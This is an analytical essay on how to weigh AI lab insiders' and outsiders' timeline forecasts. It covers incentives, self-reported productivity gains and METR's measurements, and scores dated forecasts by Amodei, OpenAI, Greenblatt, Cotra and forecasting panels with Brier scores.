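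Amodei's call to slow down looks like a statement against his own interest. In an essay on 12 September, he urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). If other companies and governments agreed, Anthropic would have to give up some of the growth it was about to sell to investors.

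However, the cost is only hypothetical, because Anthropic has not offered to slow down alone. Mowshowitz notes that in its filing the company treats a slowdown as something for the whole industry. Earlier in the year, it had dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities got far ahead of safety research. One executive explained, Semafor reported, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

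Such calls can also help a company. A warning that AI is dangerously powerful partly advertises it, and an industry-wide slowdown could protect the leading company. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* makes a related complaint about an earlier warning, which Anthropic published only after raising money and filing to go public. But a chief executive who sincerely expected dangerous AI soon, and thought rivals would carry on regardless, would probably also ask everyone to slow down together. Since we would expect the essay either way, it should not change an outsider's forecast very much. If Anthropic paused alone, that would be much stronger evidence.

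Prediction markets penalise errors more directly. The Information reported that companies were trying to stop employees from betting with confidential information. At the time, traders on the two largest markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI in the following year. An employee who knew that AGI was close could have made money at those odds. But the bets paid out on an announcement, which depends on a company's choice of words, and the companies' restrictions may have kept the best-informed people from betting.

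### Honest mistakes about speed

None of these tests would detect someone who sincerely misjudges the evidence. The best-known example is a METR trial from early 2025, in which 16 experienced open-source developers could use AI only on randomly chosen tasks. They thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but their tasks took 19% longer with it.

METR (2026) no longer found a slowdown in a second trial, which began in August 2025. AI made returning developers about 18% faster and new recruits about 4% faster, although neither result clearly ruled out zero. Selection probably made these gains look smaller than they were. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they were holding back certain tasks for the same reason.

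The gap between how fast people felt and how fast they were is still a reason to be cautious about self-reports. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much more valuable AI made their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. The difference makes sense if people use AI for quick jobs they would otherwise have skipped. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

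In May 2026 METR criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 carried very little risk from automated research. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion, but because of other evidence. Anthropic was using weak survey data to reassure people, so its mistakes do not all favour short timelines.

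In April 2026, Anthropic published a figure based on reports from staff using Claude Mythos Preview, who said they were about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that someone might need four times as long to repeat last week's work without AI, yet get much less than four times the benefit from AI, because some of that work was only worth doing with it. Its writer guessed that AI was worth about as much as having everyone work 1.55 times as fast, and thought that Anthropic employees who had considered the question carefully would give a number closer to 1.5 than to 4.

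If the fourfold gain were real, the writer would expect AI to automate coding in about 1.3 years instead of four. An honest mistake about today's productivity could therefore make a forecast nearly three years too early.

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to estimate how much AI raised researchers' productivity without relying on self-reports. He started from the amount of code Anthropic's staff merged per day, which was eight times as much as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helped with nothing else, a standard economic model gives a productivity gain of the square root of eight, or 2.8. The gain falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up routine code more than important code, and to around 2 if AI also writes about 1.8 times as many lines for the same job. Kwa settled on about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagreed.

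Redwood's writer also suggested a rough way to convert these gains into faster AI progress. The method raises the productivity gain to the power of 0.55, because research also needs computing power for experiments. It then applies the result to two-thirds of progress, because the other third comes from bigger training runs.

| Source of the estimate | Productivity gain | Resulting speed of AI progress |
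|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff, spring 2026 | 4 times | About 1.75 times |
| Kwa, July 2026 | 2.5 times | About 1.4 times |
| Redwood Research, spring 2026 | 1.55 times | About 1.2 times |

METR's November assessment fits the staff's figure best. If progress had doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. By this formula, that requires a productivity gain of about 4.2. The staff may still have been wrong in the spring, because Anthropic had better models by the autumn and the formula is rough. But an outsider who kept discounting their reports because of the 2025 trial would have missed a real change.

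### The pressure on academics

Academics can face pressure in the opposite direction. In 2009 Legg wrote that most of the AGI researchers he knew left the term out of their papers because they feared colleagues would think they were cranks. He later recalled that DeepMind's first safety hire, in about 2013, would only work on the subject part-time because it might hurt his career.

The same arithmetic applies to academics. If they would say "long" 90% of the time when timelines are long and 30% of the time when timelines are short, a reader who gave short timelines a 30% chance should lower that to 12.5% on hearing "long". If worries about their standing led academics to say "long" 70% of the time when timelines are short, the reader should lower it only to 25%.

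The pressure is probably weaker now that AGI is a common subject of research and news. It also can't explain all of academics' scepticism. Field and colleagues kept their participants anonymous by default, which should have made it safer to admit short timelines. The academics were still more doubtful about explosive growth than the lab researchers.

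## Score the dated forecasts that insiders and outsiders have made

Insiders' motives would matter less if their past forecasts had proved accurate. To score a forecast, we need a date, a checkable milestone and a probability. Lab leaders usually give a date but are vaguer about the milestone and probability. Sarma and colleagues warn that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to judge calibration, which is whether events given a 30% chance, for example, happen about 30% of the time.

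The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The probability is written as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. A 6% forecast scores 0.004 if the event doesn't happen and 0.88 if it does.

### Amodei's forecast about code

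In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, which meant by September 2025. He added that in twelve months it might be writing "essentially all of the code". He gave no probability and did not say whose code he meant.

The 90% forecast missed its date. Ryan Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research that November that, as he understood it, the forecast had not come true, though he called the situation "somewhat complicated". He thought AI probably wrote a majority of the code that Anthropic's staff committed to their codebase. Alphabet put the AI-generated share of Google's new code at 50% in 2026, and by that October AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code. Amodei was right about the direction but too early, probably by a year or more for the software industry as a whole. It is harder to tell how late the milestone was at Anthropic,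 because the eightfold rise in merged code that Kwa (2026) analysed measures volume, not the share that AI wrote.

Even if the forecast had come true, outsiders would have learned less from it than it seemed. Greenblatt noted that some Anthropic employees estimated that Claude made them only 20% to 40% faster, when it was already writing much of their code.

### OpenAI's research intern

*OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (Ammon News, 2026) reports two goals that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set in October 2025. He called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, warned that "we absolutely may be quite wrong" about the dates. Greenblatt could not tell how far they were predictions rather than ambitions.

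On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that "according to our measurements" it had reached the first goal. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday in the research organisation. But they did very little high-level planning, and people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

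This probably counts as a hit, because the definition allows for human direction. Calling it a hit is generous, though, since OpenAI both wrote the definition and measured the result, and Altman's "plausible" is too vague to score. A company also has some control over whether it meets its own goals, but not over when AGI arrives.

The 2028 goal is harder, but OpenAI describes even that system as working under human supervision. Meeting the goal would not show that AI could do AI research without people.

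### Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI

Anthropic's forecast is the most important test, because it is close to a forecast of AGI and can be checked soon. Its wording has varied. In his essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might take much longer. In March 2025 the company cited that essay in a blog post and wrote "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The policy submission that the post introduced went back to "could emerge", but also said that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029.

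Greenblatt took "we expect" to mean more than 50% and thought "could" might mean anything above about 25%. He used 50% for the sake of argument. If powerful AI does not arrive in time, a 50% forecast scores 0.25 and a 25% forecast only 0.06, so a company that has used both wordings can later cite whichever looks better.

He also made the milestone testable. From Amodei's description, he inferred that powerful AI could do three kinds of work with little or no human help:

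- AI research and development;
- the remote part of scientific research at most companies or labs, in most relevant fields;
- the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

If AI is obviously incapable of all three at the start of July 2027, he would call the forecast clearly false. The forecast does not require the AI to be publicly released, or enough computing power to replace everyone at once.

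Greenblatt gave the forecast a 6% chance, mainly because of the trend in METR's "time horizon". An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the AI completes half the time. The trend pointed to about 16 hours by the end of 2026, far short of what automating a lab's engineering would require. He thought that only an algorithmic breakthrough could close the gap in time, and that breakthroughs of that size came about once a decade. He expected that powerful AI might take another one to four years even after AI had automated engineering.

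He then worked backwards from March 2027 to describe the intermediate progress needed to meet Anthropic's date. The table compares part of that path with what labs and researchers have reported since.

| Date | What Anthropic's date required | What labs and researchers reported |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Engineers 1.8 times as fast; AI usually completes day-long tasks | Engineers about 1.6 times as fast at OpenAI and Anthropic; AI matches Anthropic's engineers on five-hour tasks about half the time (*My picture of the present in AI*, April) |
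| September 2026 | Engineers 5 times as fast; AI usually completes tasks of many months | People step in during more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks (OpenAI, September) |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | 88% of code changes still need a person (Google DeepMind, October) |

In spring 2026, progress was only slightly behind the forecast path. Greenblatt had expected engineers to be about 1.75 times as fast by December, and he estimated that they had nearly reached that speed in April. The later rows show a larger shortfall in how much AI can do alone, but they come from Anthropic's competitors, and Anthropic may be further ahead. Cotra reports that Anthropic's staff informally estimated their speed-up at about 12 times, though staff have overestimated such gains before.

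By December 2026, AI had clearly met the part of Amodei's description of powerful AI that involves proving unsolved theorems. In September, *Live Science* reported that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. A proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November, also with AI. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the proofs. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (spring 2026), Greenblatt found that AI's judgement was improving much more slowly than its ability to carry out long tasks with checkable results. Powerful AI would also need that judgement in fields such as biology.

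AI is improving quickly at ordinary remote work but still falls short. Anthropic reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an AI's work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. The best score when the index appeared in October 2025 was 2.5%. But 41.3% is far from "the vast majority" of jobs, and a job involves more than separate projects.

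Nobody has shown that AI can do AI research by itself. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, but people could still be choosing the projects and judging the results. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, projected from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research would plausibly be near full automation by the end of that year. If that projection is right, Anthropic's forecast would fail Greenblatt's test by only about six months.

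The Brier score does not measure how narrowly a forecast missed its date. A forecast of powerful AI by July 2027 gets the same score whether the technology arrives in December 2027 or in 2060. That difference matters a great deal to someone choosing between Hassabis's dates and the LEAP panel's median of 2050.

The forecast will probably fail, but a failure would be weak evidence about Anthropic's judgement. If Anthropic meant that the forecast had a 50% chance of coming true, it gave failure a 50% chance, while Greenblatt gave it 94%. A failure would therefore favour his view by a likelihood ratio of only 1.9, whereas a success would favour Anthropic's by a ratio of about 8.

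### How outsiders did in 2026

Greenblatt may prove right about powerful AI and still have been wrong about the pace of research. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, while METR estimated about two. But the figures are not quite comparable. Greenblatt's forecast was presumably for AI's contribution alone, since in April he estimated that AI tools were making overall AI progress 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. METR measured the speed-up from all causes, at one company and on well-specified tasks.

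On METR's best guesses, AI alone sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.8, which is still well above Greenblatt's range. But if the overall speedup were 1.3, the low end of what METR thought plausible, AI's 80% share of the increase would give a factor of 1.24, which is within his range. His forecast was probably too low, but METR's estimate is too uncertain to be sure. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, used his private estimate of 1.7 in one of its models. That estimate doesn't make his forecast more accurate, because it was for research labour, which has to speed up much more than overall progress does.

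In a related forecast in November 2025, Greenblatt gave a 15% chance that, by the end of 2026, AI would help a lab's engineering as much as making all its engineers more than ten times as fast. He estimated that a tenfold gain would make overall progress only about 70% faster. If AI has made Anthropic's progress 80% faster, then by his conversion the event he thought unlikely has happened. But the conversion is rough, and about one in seven of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 15% chance should happen.

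Other outsiders who follow AI closely also underestimated how fast it would progress. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, although the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra called her month-old forecast much too conservative and guessed that the figure would pass 100 hours by December. She doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to measure it, so we may never be able to score this new forecast properly.

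Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He had expected time horizons on easily checked software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but they were about 20 times as long. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also says that coding agents had improved faster than its forecasters expected.

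Larger groups made the same kind of error. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 and later scored the questions that had come due. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters typically gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts typically gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google both reached that standard in July 2025.

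The most sceptical quarter of a 2025 expert panel gave AI at most about a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI solved one about a year later. The score for this quarter doesn't represent the whole panel.

| Forecaster | Event | Probability | Status in December 2026 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, as Greenblatt read it | Powerful AI by early 2027 | 50% | Open | 0.25 either way |
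| Greenblatt | The same | 6% | Open | 0.004 if it fails, 0.88 if it happens |
| Greenblatt | AI worth a tenfold engineering speed-up by end of 2026 | 15% | Possibly met at Anthropic | 0.72 if so |
| Cotra | AI research fully automated by end of 2026 | 10% | Not shown | 0.01 if it fails |
| Superforecasters | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | Happened | 0.95 |
| Subject experts | The same | 8.6% | Happened | 0.84 |
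| Sceptical quarter of the 2025 panel | Millennium Prize problem by 2040 | 30% at most | Happened | 0.49 or worse |

### Whether insiders have been more accurate

Lab leaders have tended to predict advances too early, and outsiders too late. Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts suggests the leaders' errors were smaller, and the events of 2026 fit that. Amodei's code forecast was wrong by perhaps a year or two, whereas many experts thought an Olympiad gold medal by 2025 was very unlikely. But this evidence covers only a handful of executives, and no public tournament appears to have scored ordinary lab staff as a separate group.

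The little evidence about staff suggests that they err in the opposite direction. On LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, someone with experience inside a lab said that typical lab employees often underpredict progress in capabilities. Another user replied that many other people do too. This is one person's impression, and no scored forecasts support it. If it is right, though, the selection effect has not made the average employee too optimistic about AI's progress.

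Anthropic's revenue projection also turned out to be too low. In late 2025 The Information reported that the company projected $70 billion of revenue for 2028. By the third quarter of 2026, its annualized revenue was already about $68 billion. Companies have reasons to give investors targets they can beat, so the projection may not have been Anthropic's honest expectation. Some readers had nonetheless taken it as a sign that the company did not believe its own forecast of powerful AI.

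A forecast's score can depend on when someone scores it. In autumn 2025, Greenblatt judged that AI was about four months behind the *AI 2027* scenario, which made the scenario's timeline look too fast. A year later, Mowshowitz wrote that METR's finding put AI research several months ahead of the scenario.

Long deadlines also make sceptics of long-range progress look worse than they are in a list of forecasts resolved so far, because a forecast about 2040 can resolve early only if the event happens. Sceptics who doubted that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem have already been proved wrong, while those who doubt that something else will happen by 2040 must wait 14 years to be proved right. Lab leaders who name dates one or two years away face the opposite problem, because their failures show up quickly.

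The misses are also correlated. Greenblatt, Cotra and the AI Futures Project all followed METR's time horizons, and the same run of coding models in early 2026 surprised all of them, so their errors are closer to one mistake than to three.

Famous examples are even less reliable, because people remember them for being spectacularly right or wrong. Geoffrey Hinton, then at Google, predicted in 2016 that AI would be better than radiologists within five years, and hospitals still employ radiologists. Critics of short timelines often cite that forecast, just as supporters cite the Olympiad result. A fair comparison would have lab staff and outsiders assign probabilities to the same questions on the same day, and would count every answer.
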